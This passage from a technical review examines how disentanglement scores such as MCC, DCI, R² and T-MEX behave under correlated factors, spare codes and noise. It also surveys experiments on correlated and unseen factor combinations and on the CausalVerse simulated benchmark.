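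Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, also scored constructed encoders, but they disagree with the first property. For a fixed degree of mixing, they want the score to rise as the factors become more dependent, because most of the information in a mixed code then concerns its own factor. By that standard, MCC behaves correctly in the middle column of the table.

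The disagreement is about what the codes are for. If the photographer's habit never changes, a code for size with some angle mixed in still predicts size well. Causal methods are meant to produce codes that stay correct when the habit does change, so the requirement of Joshi and colleagues is better for them.

Almudévar and Ortega propose two scores. Minimality is the share of a code's information that concerns its best-matching factor, and sufficiency is the share of a factor's information that its best code contains. They tested both on 108 trained encoders, varying the dependence between the factors while keeping the encoders fixed. As dependence grew, sufficiency still predicted which encoders would support accurate classifiers trained on 1,000 samples, while the other scores became much less informative. Minimality most reliably indicated whether a code was unaffected by interventions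 on other factors. These results support using the two scores to rank encoders, although both require sorting values into bins, which becomes impractical when a factor or its representation has many dimensions.

### Missing factors and spare codes

In the audit, an encoder that keeps one of ten independent factors and discards the rest gets an MCC of 1, because the code averages only over matched pairs and the single pair matches perfectly. Dividing by the number of true factors, as in the formula given earlier, would give 0.1. This false positive therefore comes from the averaging convention, which a reader can check.

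Conventions for MCC vary in other ways too, so two papers' values may not be comparable. When codes outnumber factors, *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (Klindt, Schott and colleagues, 2020) adds noise channels to the list of factors and then averages over the real factors only. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) fits a small network from each code to each factor and averages the best R² for each factor. It doesn't match codes to factors one-to-one, so a single code can count for two factors.

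R² handles missing factors more sensibly. When factors are independent, it is about equal to the fraction retained, so retaining three of ten factors gives a score of about 0.3. The audit's results for DCI disentanglement are inconsistent. A proof shows that the score tends to 1 however many factors are missing, because a factor that no code predicts has no importance and drops out of the weighted average. In the experiment, however, the score declines steadily as factors disappear. The discrepancy may arise because tree-based software often rescales the importances for each factor to add up to 1, even when it cannot predict that factor.

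An encoder can drop a factor without losing information if the factors it keeps determine the missing one. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a circuit in which temperature determines resistance, and current times resistance gives voltage, so an encoder that keeps only temperature and current has lost nothing. R² and DCI disentanglement stayed close to 1 when the dropped factor was a function of one other factor. When it depended on two others, as voltage does, both scores fell even though no information was lost. MCC stayed at 1, as it does whatever the encoder drops. R² fell because the regression used was too limited, and one flexible enough to learn multiplication could predict voltage.

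Extra codes cause different errors. For a linearly entangled encoder, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per factor to about 0.80 with ten, probably because some mixtures happen to lie close to a single factor. With five factors and codes pointing in random directions, the code closest to a given factor typically has a correlation of about 0.7 with it when there are eight codes, and about 0.9 when there are 50. The predictor relies mostly on these close codes, and the weighting by importance largely discounts the rest, so the score is high even though most of the representation is still mixed.

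Conversely, MCC understates recovery when several codes share one factor. If one code holds the sine of the camera angle and another the cosine, the two together determine the angle, but MCC can match only one of them to it. In the audit, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to about 0.65 with ten, although every factor remained fully recoverable. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1 because each code still depended on only one factor.

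Scores that examine codes one at a time can also miss contamination. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) gives the example of a yes-or-no factor that depends on whether two binary codes differ. Neither code alone reveals the factor, so most scores would not detect the contamination.

R² is also sensitive to extra codes. It collapsed for an encoder with one invertible nonlinear code per factor and further codes that combined factors. The audit therefore marks R² as not robust to extra codes in its final table, although its opening summary lists R² as robust to them.

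### How high pure noise can score

A factor and an unrelated code have a true correlation of zero, but in a sample of n their measured correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The matching step in MCC then selects the largest of these chance correlations. With m codes to choose from, Joshi and colleagues put the MCC of pure noise at about

√(2 ln m / n)

or more, when codes far outnumber factors. In their experiments, noise scored 0.83 with half as many codes as samples. They conclude that MCC is unreliable once the number of codes exceeds a tenth of the number of samples.

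Their formula does not support a rule about that ratio, because the number of codes enters only through its logarithm.

| Codes | Samples | Codes per sample | √(2 ln m / n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 64 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 4,096 | 400 | 10 | 0.20 |

The case with 4,096 codes exceeds the limit about a hundredfold, yet it has a lower noise level than the first row, which satisfies the rule. The appendix lists values of 0.21, 0.30, 0.48 and 0.68 for ratios of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The formula gives these values for ten codes with 100, 50, 20 and 10 samples, so the rule appears to be based on very small samples.

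The 0.83 is hard to explain. With 20 samples, the best of ten unrelated Gaussian codes typically correlates at about 0.4 with a given factor, and with five codes and ten samples the figure would be about 0.5. A one-to-one matching cannot give a higher average correlation than assigning every factor its best code. The appendix attributes the gap partly to the heavy tails of small-sample statistics, but these estimates already use the exact small-sample distribution.

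The broader advice to score a noise encoder with the same numbers of codes, factors and samples does not depend on the rule. If the noise encoder's MCC is 0.2, chance makes little difference to an MCC of 0.95 but could account for most of an MCC of 0.3. Consecutive video frames resemble one another, so they provide fewer independent samples than there are frames.

The inflation is also avoidable. Buchholz and colleagues fit the transformation between codes and factors on half the samples and compute MCC on the other half, where a chance match is unlikely to recur. Splitting 400 samples this way would lower the score for noise from 0.20 to about 0.06, even with 4,096 codes.

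Joshi and colleagues calculated R² on held-out samples, so it stayed close to zero for noise throughout the audit. A linear regression with as many codes as samples can predict any factor perfectly from noise on the samples used to fit it. DCI disentanglement rose moderately when there were many codes relative to samples, especially with few codes per factor.

### T-MEX: testing what a code should not contain

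When camera angle and cup size are correlated, one can guess the angle from a code that contains only size, so it is hard to tell whether a code contains the angle itself. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two cases by holding the other factors fixed. Among cups of the same size, a code will vary with the angle if it contains some information about the angle, and will not if it contains only size.

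Their score, test-based measurement exclusivity (T-MEX), starts from a stated measurement model, a table with a 1 wherever a factor should influence a code and a 0 everywhere else. For every factor i and code j, a statistical test then checks whether

code j is independent of factor i, given all the other factors.

A rejection counts as a detected link. T-MEX is the number of entries where the detected links differ from the stated ones, so lower is better. Even a perfect encoder may score above zero. If a model has two absent links and the test detects every real one, the expected score at a 5% significance level is up to 0.1.

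In a simulation, Yao, Huang and colleagues trained a multiview encoder to isolate one factor, z₁, from two others that depend on it, z₂ and z₃. They compared the fully trained encoder with one stopped after 51 training steps and with a corrupted version, made by adding 0.2z₂ − 0.1z₃ to the fully trained encoder's code. They averaged the scores over 50 datasets of 4,096 samples.

| Encoder | T-MEX | R² for z₁ | R² for z₂ | R² for z₃ |
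|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Corrupted | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The simulation's equations reduce to z₂ = 3z₁ plus three independent noise terms of variance 1, so z₁ accounts for 9/12 of the variance of z₂, and a perfect code for z₁ must predict z₂ with an R² of 0.75. The fully trained encoder's R² of 0.75 for z₂ therefore does not show that its code includes z₂. Adding z₂ and z₃ to the code lowered the R² for both, which makes the corrupted encoder look cleaner than the original. T-MEX detected both unwanted links in every dataset.

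The experiment also included a treatment and an outcome that z₁ influences. When Yao, Huang and colleagues used each code to adjust for z₁, the error in the estimated treatment effect closely followed T-MEX but had no clear relation to R².

The next experiment used 2,400 classifiers trained to recognise grooming in videos of ants from a randomised trial of a chemical exposure. Here the model requires the predicted behaviour to depend on the exposure only through the true behaviour. Among classifiers with over 80% accuracy, those that passed the test gave less biased estimates of the exposure's effect (p = 0.0047). The p-value overstates the evidence because the classifiers all used the same videos and pretrained image features, so they are not independent observations.

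Passing the test does not guarantee an unbiased estimate either. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of grooming and 90% of other behaviour, regardless of exposure. It passes, but if exposure raises the frequency of grooming by ten percentage points, the measured rise will be only eight.

T-MEX is only as reliable as its tests for dependence. When the factors held fixed are continuous, no valid test can detect every kind of dependence, and Yao, Huang and colleagues use one that checks only for changes in an average. Strong correlation between factors makes dependence harder to detect. If the size and angle of cups are strongly correlated, for example, few cups of the same size appear at different angles. If size determines angle exactly, there are no such cups, and the test cannot detect even the link between angle and its own code.

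False detections also become more likely as the number of tests grows. With ten factors and ten codes, 90 links should be absent, so testing at the 5% level could produce 4.5 false detections on average even with a perfect encoder. Yao, Huang and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple testing when all the tests use the same samples.

T-MEX also counts links without measuring their strength. Given enough data, a trace of information about camera angle counts as much as a large share of it. In the simulation, the barely trained encoder got a better T-MEX score than the corrupted one, although its code held much less information about z₁.

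Finding the correct causal graph does not show that each code captures a single factor. Yao, Huang and colleagues simulated 100 systems in which one code mixed two of three factors, then ran a standard causal discovery algorithm on the codes. The algorithm returned the correct graph for 77 of the systems.

### Reading a score from correlated data

If a simulator or laboratory can vary the factors independently, the simplest remedy is to score the trained encoder on fresh data in which the factors are uncorrelated. This removes the distortion in MCC even if the training data were correlated, because the distortion comes from the data used for scoring. However, the fresh data will include combinations of factors that were rare or absent in the training data, and a low score may partly reflect poor performance on those combinations.

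A single score is rarely enough when only correlated data are available. *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2022) compares MCC with R, the square root of R² from a linear regression. MCC can never exceed R on the same samples, because R uses all the codes to predict each factor and MCC uses only one. When the factors are independent, a large gap indicates that the information is present but spread across codes, as with the 45-degree rotation. A small gap proves little if the factors are correlated, since the encoder in the middle column of the first table reaches an MCC of 0.99 at a correlation of 0.9. T-MEX can then check for contamination directly, if there are enough samples in which one factor varies while the others stay nearly fixed.

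The scores also need reference points from the same data. In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, Lachapelle, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) reported scores for a randomly initialised encoder and for one trained with the true factors as labels, alongside those of every method. Most of the competing methods had a high R² and a low MCC, which suggests that they had recovered the factors as a group but had not separated them.

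Pure noise shows what scores chance alone can produce. An untrained network is a different baseline because it still passes on some of the information in its input, so it may score well before it has learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports this problem in language models.

Suppose a method has an MCC of 0.85, an untrained network 0.80 and a supervised one 0.99. Although 0.85 looks high alone, training has closed only about a quarter of the gap between the untrained and supervised networks. The supervised ceiling can be misleading too. If the pictures are noisy, a network trained to predict size may partly infer it from the camera angle, which works only while the photographer keeps matching angle to size. Scoring all three encoders again on the rare pictures that break this habit, such as tall cups seen from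 below, would show how much each score depends on it.

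## Experiments with correlated factors and unseen combinations

With simulated images, researchers can set the correlation between two factors exactly and change nothing else, which is rarely possible with photographs or the internal features of a language model. In 2021, Träuble and colleagues used this control in the first large study of disentanglement on correlated data. They trained 4,260 models to test whether real networks mix correlated factors, as their proposition suggests.

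### Setting the correlation

They started from three image collections whose factors are independent by design. Shapes3D shows a coloured object in a plain room, dSprites shows flat shapes on a blank background, and MPI3D shows a robot arm holding an object. From these they made five training sets, each with one correlated pair of factors:

- object size and azimuth (the viewing angle) in Shapes3D
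- orientation and horizontal position in dSprites
- two degrees of freedom of the arm in MPI3D
- object colour and object size in Shapes3D
- object colour and azimuth in Shapes3D

The remaining factors stayed uniform and independent. With both correlated factors rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the sampling distribution is

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − c₂)² / 2σ²).

Here σ is the width of the band of common combinations around the line c₁ = c₂, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. Träuble and colleagues used σ values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, plus an infinite σ as the uncorrelated control. If the factors vary continuously, the formula gives correlation coefficients of about 0.77, 0.40, 0.16 and 0, respectively.

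They trained the six VAE methods that Locatello and colleagues had examined, each with six settings and five random seeds, for 180 models per training set and width. The first three training sets used all four widths and the two involving colour used only the two narrowest, for a total of 2,880 models. They used the other 1,380 models to test a repair that relies on pairs of images.

### What the models learned

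Träuble and colleagues measured how much each pair of factors shared codes. They used the same importances as DCI and linked a code to a factor when its importance exceeded a threshold. The entanglement score for two factors is the highest threshold at which shared codes connect them, so a higher score means the factors are harder to separate. The table gives the average score of the correlated pair, with the median for all other pairs in brackets.

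| σ | Approximate correlation | Shapes3D: size, azimuth | dSprites: orientation, position | MPI3D: two arm movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0 | 0.08 (0.08) | 0.11 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.15) |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.17 (0.15) |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.19 (0.16) |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.20 (0.16) |

On Shapes3D, the score of the correlated pair rose almost fivefold while the other pairs hardly changed. The two training sets with colour gave similar results, with scores of 0.29 and 0.25 at the narrowest width. The score also rose on dSprites and MPI3D, but only slightly.

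All six methods showed the effect. FactorVAE separated size from azimuth very well in the uncorrelated control (0.03) but had the worst score of the six at σ = 0.2 (0.48). This would be expected if its penalty on dependent codes does harm when the factors are correlated.

The mixed codes also had the predicted sum-and-difference form. In the Shapes3D model with the best DCI score at σ = 0.2, one code followed the correlation, with size and azimuth changing together, and another measured departures from it.

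The usual scores mostly did not reflect this. Averaged over all factors, they showed no clear trend as the correlation grew, because one badly mixed pair has little effect on the average. DCI did reveal the problem when Träuble and colleagues computed it for only the two correlated factors. They also found that a standard measure of unfairness rose with the correlation. It measures how much a prediction of one factor depends on the other. If one factor were a person's sex and the other a job-related trait, decisions based on the mixed codes could discriminate by sex.

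### Repairs with labels and with pairs of images

A few labels can partly undo the mixing after training. Träuble and colleagues found the two codes most important for the correlated factors, fitted a linear regression from them to the true factor values, and replaced the codes with the predictions. On Shapes3D at σ = 0.2, 100 labelled images lowered the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 lowered it to 0.15. At σ = 0.4, 100 labels lowered it from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the level of the uncorrelated pairs.

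Linear regression works here because the codes are roughly a linear mixture of two ordered quantities. It can fail for colour, which has no natural order. A small neural network trained on 1,000 labels did better in that case, but it lowered the score for colour and azimuth only from 0.25 to 0.20. Those labels also came from images in which the factors were independent. To get similar labels, a photographer would have to find and label many pictures of tall cups seen from below, which the collection lacks.

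The other repair changes the training data. Ada-GVAE, an existing method, trains on pairs of images that differ in only some of their factors, without labels for which ones. It finds the codes that differ most between the two images and forces the rest to match. In this study, exactly one factor changed within each pair. If only the angle changes, codes for the sum and difference of the angle and another factor both change, so the encoder can't satisfy the constraint until one code represents the angle alone.

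With such pairs, the models often reached a perfect DCI score at every correlation strength. The pairs did not have to break the correlation. When angle changed, its new value came from the angles common for that size. In further experiments, in which the researchers could intervene on some factors when making the pairs, the result held even at σ = 0.1, a correlation of about 0.94. Knowing that everything else in the two images is identical resolves the ambiguity. A photographer can make such a pair by moving the camera around a cup, but cannot photograph the same person with a different sex or height.

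### Two weaker requirements than independence

Other researchers kept the unpaired images and changed what they required of the codes. Suppose the photographer takes 100 pictures, using two cup sizes and two camera heights.

| | High camera | Low camera |
|---|---|---|
| Tall cup | 45 | 5 |
| Short cup | 5 | 45 |

If the factors were independent, every cell would hold 25 pictures. Here they are correlated, so correct codes for size and angle share 0.37 nats of information, and a penalty on shared information penalizes correct codes.

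Conditional independence is a weaker requirement because it compares only pictures in the same row or column. Among tall cups, a correct code for size is constant, so it gives no information about the code for angle, whatever the numbers in the cells. Factorised support is weaker still in one respect, since it ignores frequencies. The support of a distribution is the set of values that can occur, and it factorises if every value of one code can occur with every value of the other. Correct codes meet this requirement as long as no cell is empty.

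The next table applies the three requirements to three encoders. Tall and high are scored as 1, and short and low as 0. In the last row, the second code is 1 for the ten pictures that break the photographer's habit and 0 for the rest.

| Codes | Independent | Conditionally independent | Support factorises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, angle | No | Yes | Yes |
| Size + angle, size − angle | No | No | No |
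| Size, whether the picture breaks the habit | Yes | No | Yes |

The sum and the difference can each take three values, but only four of the nine combinations occur, so the support does not factorise. The last encoder's codes are independent, because one picture in ten breaks the habit among both tall and short cups, and together the codes still determine the angle. An algorithm that minimises the information shared between codes would therefore select this encoder over the correct one. Factorised support does not distinguish the two. Only conditional independence rules out the wrong one, but applying it requires labels to sort the pictures into rows and columns.

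If the two rare cells were empty, both requirements would stop helping. The support of the correct codes would no longer factorise, and because size would determine angle, any codes for noise-free pictures would be conditionally independent.

### Conditional independence in practice

Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, proved that if two factors share information and their codes are forced to share none, at least one code must lack some of the information about its own factor, even when labels are available. They worked this out for two Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.8, observed with a little noise, and then changed the correlation to zero.

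| Training objective | Variance explained at correlation 0.8 | Variance explained at correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the labels | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Predict the labels, no shared information | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Predict the labels, conditional independence | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Ordinary regression estimates the first factor as 0.81 times its own noisy measurement plus 0.14 times the second factor's measurement. (These figures imply a noise variance of 0.1, although the paper's text gives 0.01.) Using the second measurement reduces the effect of noise when the factors are correlated, but adds error when they aren't. Requiring conditional independence prevents the estimate from using the second measurement, which lowers performance by one percentage point on the training distribution but raises it by more than three after the shift.

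For images, Funke and colleagues enforced the requirement with a second network. Their algorithm selects the images in a batch that share the same value of one attribute, such as all the smiling faces, and shuffles the codes for the other attributes among them. The second network is trained to distinguish the shuffled combinations of codes from the real ones, and the encoder is trained to prevent it from doing so.

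They tested it on pairs of partly covered handwritten digits, each a 3 or an 8, that usually matched in training. Its accuracy stayed stable when the digits matched at a different rate at test time, while accuracy fell with the other two objectives. When little of the digits was covered, training on labels alone was enough, because the network didn't have to predict one digit from the other. Correlation therefore harms a supervised encoder most when the images are ambiguous.

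They also sampled celebrity photographs so that most men smiled and most women did not. A network trained on labels alone misclassified 49% of the rare unsmiling men. Enforcing conditional independence reduced this to 25%, a large improvement but still a high error rate. The method needs discrete attributes, labels for at least some of the images, and a decision about which correlations the network should ignore. It is best suited to fairness problems, where the user already knows the sensitive attribute, and offers little to someone who doesn't know what the factors are.

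### Factorised support in practice

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, used the weakest requirement because it needs no labels. For each pair of codes, they recombine the values in a training batch in every possible way and measure the distance from each combination to the nearest one that occurs in the batch. The penalty is the largest of these distances, summed over all pairs of codes. With the sum-and-difference codes above, a tall cup seen from above has a sum of 2, and a tall cup seen from below has a difference of 1. Recombining these values gives (2, 1). The nearest pairs that occur are (2, 0) and (1, 1), both at a distance of 1, so the penalty is 1. For separate codes, it is 0.

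The penalty would also be zero if every image were encoded as the same point, so a second network must still be able to reconstruct each image from its code. The last row of the encoder table suggests that the requirement does not determine the encoding by itself, and Roth and colleagues say they also rely on the bias of the network's architecture.

They trained more than 20,000 models on correlated images and scored them on uncorrelated ones, so correlation did not distort the scores. The table shows median DCI disentanglement on Shapes3D, out of 100. Each correlated pair has σ = 0.1, and three pairs include all six factors. In the last row, one factor is correlated with all the others at σ = 0.2.

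| Correlation in training | β-VAE | β-VAE with support penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 91.2 |
| One pair | 71.6 | 80.9 |
| Two pairs | 55.6 | 67.6 |
| Three pairs | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| One factor with all others | 38.0 | 63.5 |

The penalty improved the score in every row, but much of the gain also appeared when the factors were uncorrelated. With three correlated pairs, both versions kept about 53% of their uncorrelated score, so by that measure the penalty improved the method's scores but not its robustness. It did improve robustness in the last row, where β-VAE kept 54% of its score and the penalised version kept 70%.

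The remaining loss may be partly because the training images also violated the new assumption. The support formally factorises, since the sampling formula gives every combination a positive probability. But at σ = 0.1 the most extreme mismatch is e⁻⁵⁰ times as likely as a perfect match (about 2 × 10⁻²²), so no dataset will contain it. In practice, a large part of the table of combinations was empty.

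Results on the other two datasets were much worse. β-VAE scored 32.2 on uncorrelated dSprites and 25.6 on uncorrelated MPI3D, and the penalty raised these scores to 49.9 and 32.8. These methods did not separate the factors well even when their assumption held, which may be why Träuble and colleagues saw only a small effect of correlation on the same datasets.

Roth and colleagues tuned each method's settings for the best results, which requires knowing the true factors. They offer a partial substitute in the support penalty, which a user could compute without labels. Across their models, a lower penalty on the training data went with better disentanglement on test data, although the relation weakened as the factors became more correlated.

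### A stronger result from 2025

Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, used the same idea to test generated images. They encode two pictures, swap a random selection of codes between them and decode the mixture. They then use a diffusion model (an image generator, here trained beforehand on the same kind of images) to check whether the result looks realistic. They also encode the new picture and check that this recovers the mixed codes, since otherwise the decoder could produce any realistic picture regardless of the codes.

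On Shapes3D the method had a DCI score of 0.837 without correlation, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.798, 0.806 and 0.801 with one, two and three correlated pairs. Jung and colleagues describe the change as introducing "0.1 correlation", but 0.1 is the value of σ, a width in the procedure they followed from Roth and colleagues. The correlation coefficient was about 0.94. In the same three-pair setting, β-VAE with the support penalty had scored 0.479.

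The correlation was therefore strong enough for a stress test, but the experiment was too small to show how robust the method is. Each correlated setting had three runs, and with three pairs the drop of 0.036 is about as large as its standard error, so the data are compatible with both no loss and a loss of 0.1. Jung and colleagues did not train the competing methods on the same correlated images, and the comparison with β-VAE does not separate the effect of the new objective from that of a more powerful decoder.

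The description of the experiment omits whether the test images were correlated and what data the diffusion model was trained on, and both could also matter. If the model was trained only on correlated images, it should treat rare combinations as unrealistic and so discourage the right codes. If it was trained on the full dataset, it had information about exactly the combinations missing from the encoder's training data.

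The method also assumes that the user specifies the right rule for how factors recombine, and Jung and colleagues did deliberately break this assumption. For attributes such as colour and size, a code may replace only the code in the same position, while for separate objects in a scene, any code may replace any other. When they used the rule for objects on Shapes3D, whose factors are attributes, the DCI score fell from 0.887 to 0.127. A user who doesn't know what kind of factors the data contain can't tell which rule to specify, and Jung and colleagues leave discovering a suitable rule to future work.

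### When combinations or values are missing

Correlated factors make some combinations rare in the training data. A harsher test is to remove those combinations entirely and then evaluate the trained model on them. This test has several versions, and the results depend heavily on which one a study uses.

| Test | Missing from training | Example with cups |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Values inside the training range | Training has cups of 8 cm and 12 cm, the test has 10 cm |
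| Recombination | Combinations of values that each occur separately | Training has tall cups and low cameras, but never together |
| Extrapolation | Values outside the training range | Training stops at 12 cm, the test has 15 cm |

*The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) tested how well disentangled models handle new combinations of familiar factor values, using three classes of VAE on two datasets. Many people expected such models to do this well, because if one code holds size and another holds angle, a new pairing is just two familiar numbers. Models with highly disentangled codes passed an easy form of the test, which left out one exact combination of all the factors, but failed a hard form, which left out every image with a certain combination of a few of them. In their conference slides, Montero and colleagues concluded that disentangled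 models generalised no better than entangled ones.

The easy form of a test on unseen combinations leaves out only one combination, which makes it close to interpolation. The training set contains almost identical images on every side of the missing combination, so a model can succeed by blending them without having learned how the factors combine. Some earlier reports of success may have relied on such tests.

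It was still unclear whether the encoder misplaced the new image among the codes, or placed it correctly and the decoder could not draw it. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) distinguished between these explanations in *Lost in Latent Space*. To get disentangled codes, they trained models on an editing task in which the model received two images and an instruction such as "shape", and had to redraw the first image with the shape of the second. The typical models they examined had alignment scores above 0.95, so poor disentanglement could not explain a failure.

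They then left out a block of combinations from each dataset and compared the reconstructions with the originals.

| Dataset | Missing combination | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Squares in the right half of the image | Right position, but an ellipse |
| Shapes3D | Pills in the second half of the colour range | Right colour, but a sphere |
| MPI3D | Cylinders in the upper half of the vertical range | Right height, but a pyramid |

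The squares on the right, which were held out of training, make up a sixth of the dSprites images. The model was still trained on squares on the left and other shapes on the right. It failed because the encoder gave the unseen squares codes that overlapped with those of training shapes in the same position. In MPI3D, the codes for unseen combinations were displaced less, but they were more scattered than those for familiar images. A decoder that receives the code of an ellipse will draw an ellipse, so a better decoder alone would not have solved the problem.

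In a larger comparison from the same period, *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), Schott and colleagues examined 17 learning approaches and covered all three kinds of test. The table gives R² on MPI3D, in per cent, for two supervised networks and four methods designed to find separate factors. The random split, in which test images resemble the training images, is the control. A negative value means the prediction was worse than always guessing the average.

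| Model | Random | Recombination | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 79.4 | −6.2 | 10.9 | −9.9 |
| Ada-GVAE | 64.5 | −3.3 | 9.5 | −3.6 |
| SlowVAE | 89.0 | −16.6 | −10.9 | −31.5 |
| PCL | 95.8 | 10.7 | 21.8 | −4.1 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.8 | 34.7 | 26.3 | 18.3 |
| Large rotation-equivariant network | 99.9 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 10.5 |

Every model did well on the control and badly on the other splits. The four disentangling methods were worse at recombination than at interpolation, whereas one would expect the opposite if they had learned to treat the factors separately. An ordinary convolutional network beat all four on every split. Some of the differences are within the variation between runs, which reached 15 points for SlowVAE, but the drop in performance from the control to the other splits is far larger. On simpler artificial images such as Shapes3D,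 the approaches had moderate success.

Disentanglement scores did not predict success in these tests. Roth and colleagues found a more favourable pattern when the correlations between factors changed. Their penalty raised both the DCI score and the accuracy of a classifier trained on the codes, and accuracy rose most under the largest shifts. This is evidence that better separation helps when familiar combinations change in frequency, but the Montero studies suggest that it doesn't help with large blocks of combinations that the model has never seen.

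### Entangled models that handled new combinations

Träuble and colleagues had found almost the reverse. Their Shapes3D model with the best DCI score at σ = 0.2 had mixed size with azimuth, but it correctly reconstructed six images whose combinations of size and azimuth had practically no chance of appearing in training. Four further models, trained with colour as one of the correlated factors, also placed unseen combinations sensibly.

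This is possible because an encoder can extend a tilted grid beyond the training data. If the codes are size plus angle and size minus angle, lines of equal size and lines of equal angle form such a grid. When the encoder extends it, a tall cup seen from below lands on the right point, even though no single code gives the cup's size. The decoder can then draw the cup if it extends the same grid. In the models of Montero and colleagues, by contrast, the grid lined up with the codes but did not continue into the missing block. A disentanglement score computed on familiar images measures only whether the grid lines up with the codes.

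It is less clear why the grid extended to the withheld combinations in one study but not the other, but the most likely reason is the choice of factors. Träuble and colleagues withheld combinations of size, viewing angle and colour, whereas all three failures in *Lost in Latent Space* involved shape. The results in *Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022) are consistent with this. When tested on unseen pairs of shape and colour, ordinary models mostly got the colour right but often drew the shape that had gone with that colour in training. Changing an object's colour has much the same effect on the image whatever the object is, while the pixels that distinguish a square from an ellipse depend on the object's position and rotation. Montero and colleagues also concluded that failure depends on how the factors combine to produce the image.

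The two sets of results also differ in strength. Träuble and colleagues inspected a handful of models, chosen for their high scores, and judged a few reconstructions by eye. This shows that an entangled model can handle new combinations, but it does not establish how often entangled models do so.

Later work has paid more attention to how a decoder turns codes into an image, as in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025). The method of Jung and colleagues trains on recombined codes from the start, so new combinations appear during training and not only in the test. After training on scenes with two or three objects, it could produce scenes with one or four. Jung and colleagues showed this with selected examples and gave no error rate. They also did not repeat the test in which a whole block of shapes and positions is missing from training.

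## Simulations with too few or mislabelled environments

Most of the experiments with correlated factors used a single pool of images. Methods that compare environments can also fail when a user has too few environments or assigns images to the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues tested both problems with CausalVerse, their collection of simulated scenes.

### The scenes and the controls

CausalVerse contains about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos from 24 scenes. Four scenes show a human figure in a room, ten show simple physical processes, five show a robot at work and five show city traffic. Every image and video comes with the true values of its factors. The number of factors ranges from three in the simplest scene to more than 100 per frame in the largest.

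The causal relations in the physics and robot scenes follow physical laws, and those in the traffic scenes follow rules such as stopping at red lights. Chen and colleagues invented the relations for the human figures. For example, gender influences clothing, while weight and eyebrows vary independently. Invented relations test a method just as well, since the method only has to recover whatever produced the images.

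Chen and colleagues also released the simulator, so researchers can change one part of the process at a time. In the videos of falling objects, setting gravity to 4.9, 9.8 or 14.7 m/s² gives three environments with the same causal graph. In the traffic scenes, researchers can change how far drivers stay behind the car ahead. Saving a frame every 0.10 seconds instead of every 0.02 leaves the physics unchanged but removes much of the information about motion in neighbouring frames. The published experiments use few of these controls, mainly the number and labelling of environments.

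### Three physics scenes with four views

The main comparison on images used three scenes of 40,000 images each. In Cylinder Spring, a cylinder compresses a spring. In Light Refraction, a ray of light bends as it enters an ink solution. In Ball on the Slope, a ball rolls across a table and up an incline. Chen and colleagues trained four methods on these images without adjusting the scenes to fit any method's assumptions. They also trained a supervised network on the true factor values as an upper bound.

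Sufficient Change, the method of Kong and colleagues, divides its codes into content, which should stay the same across environments, and style, which may change. It uses the environment label to select a transformation of the style codes. The environments here were four views of each scene. Mechanism Sparsity favours models in which few factors influence one another. Multiview looks for what different versions of an image have in common. Contrastive Learning trains a network to recognise when two altered images come from the same original.

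| Method | MCC, Ball on the Slope | MCC, Cylinder Spring | MCC, Light Refraction | Average MCC | Average R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive Learning | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

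The supervised scores show that the images contain the necessary information and that the shared network can extract it. Three of the other methods have a high R² and a low MCC, so a regression on all their codes predicts the factors well, but few individual codes correlate strongly with a single factor.

The causal methods may contribute little to the high R² values. Every method started from an image network pretrained on ordinary photographs, and the comparison doesn't include that network alone as a baseline. For Contrastive Learning, Chen and colleagues discarded the final layers after training and scored the representation beneath them, which has 512 codes for at most seven factors. The benchmark cites Buchholz and colleagues as the source of this method, but its version compares altered copies of images instead of environments with interventions, so the MCC of 0.43 is not evidence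 about their theorem.

### Factors that follow from other factors

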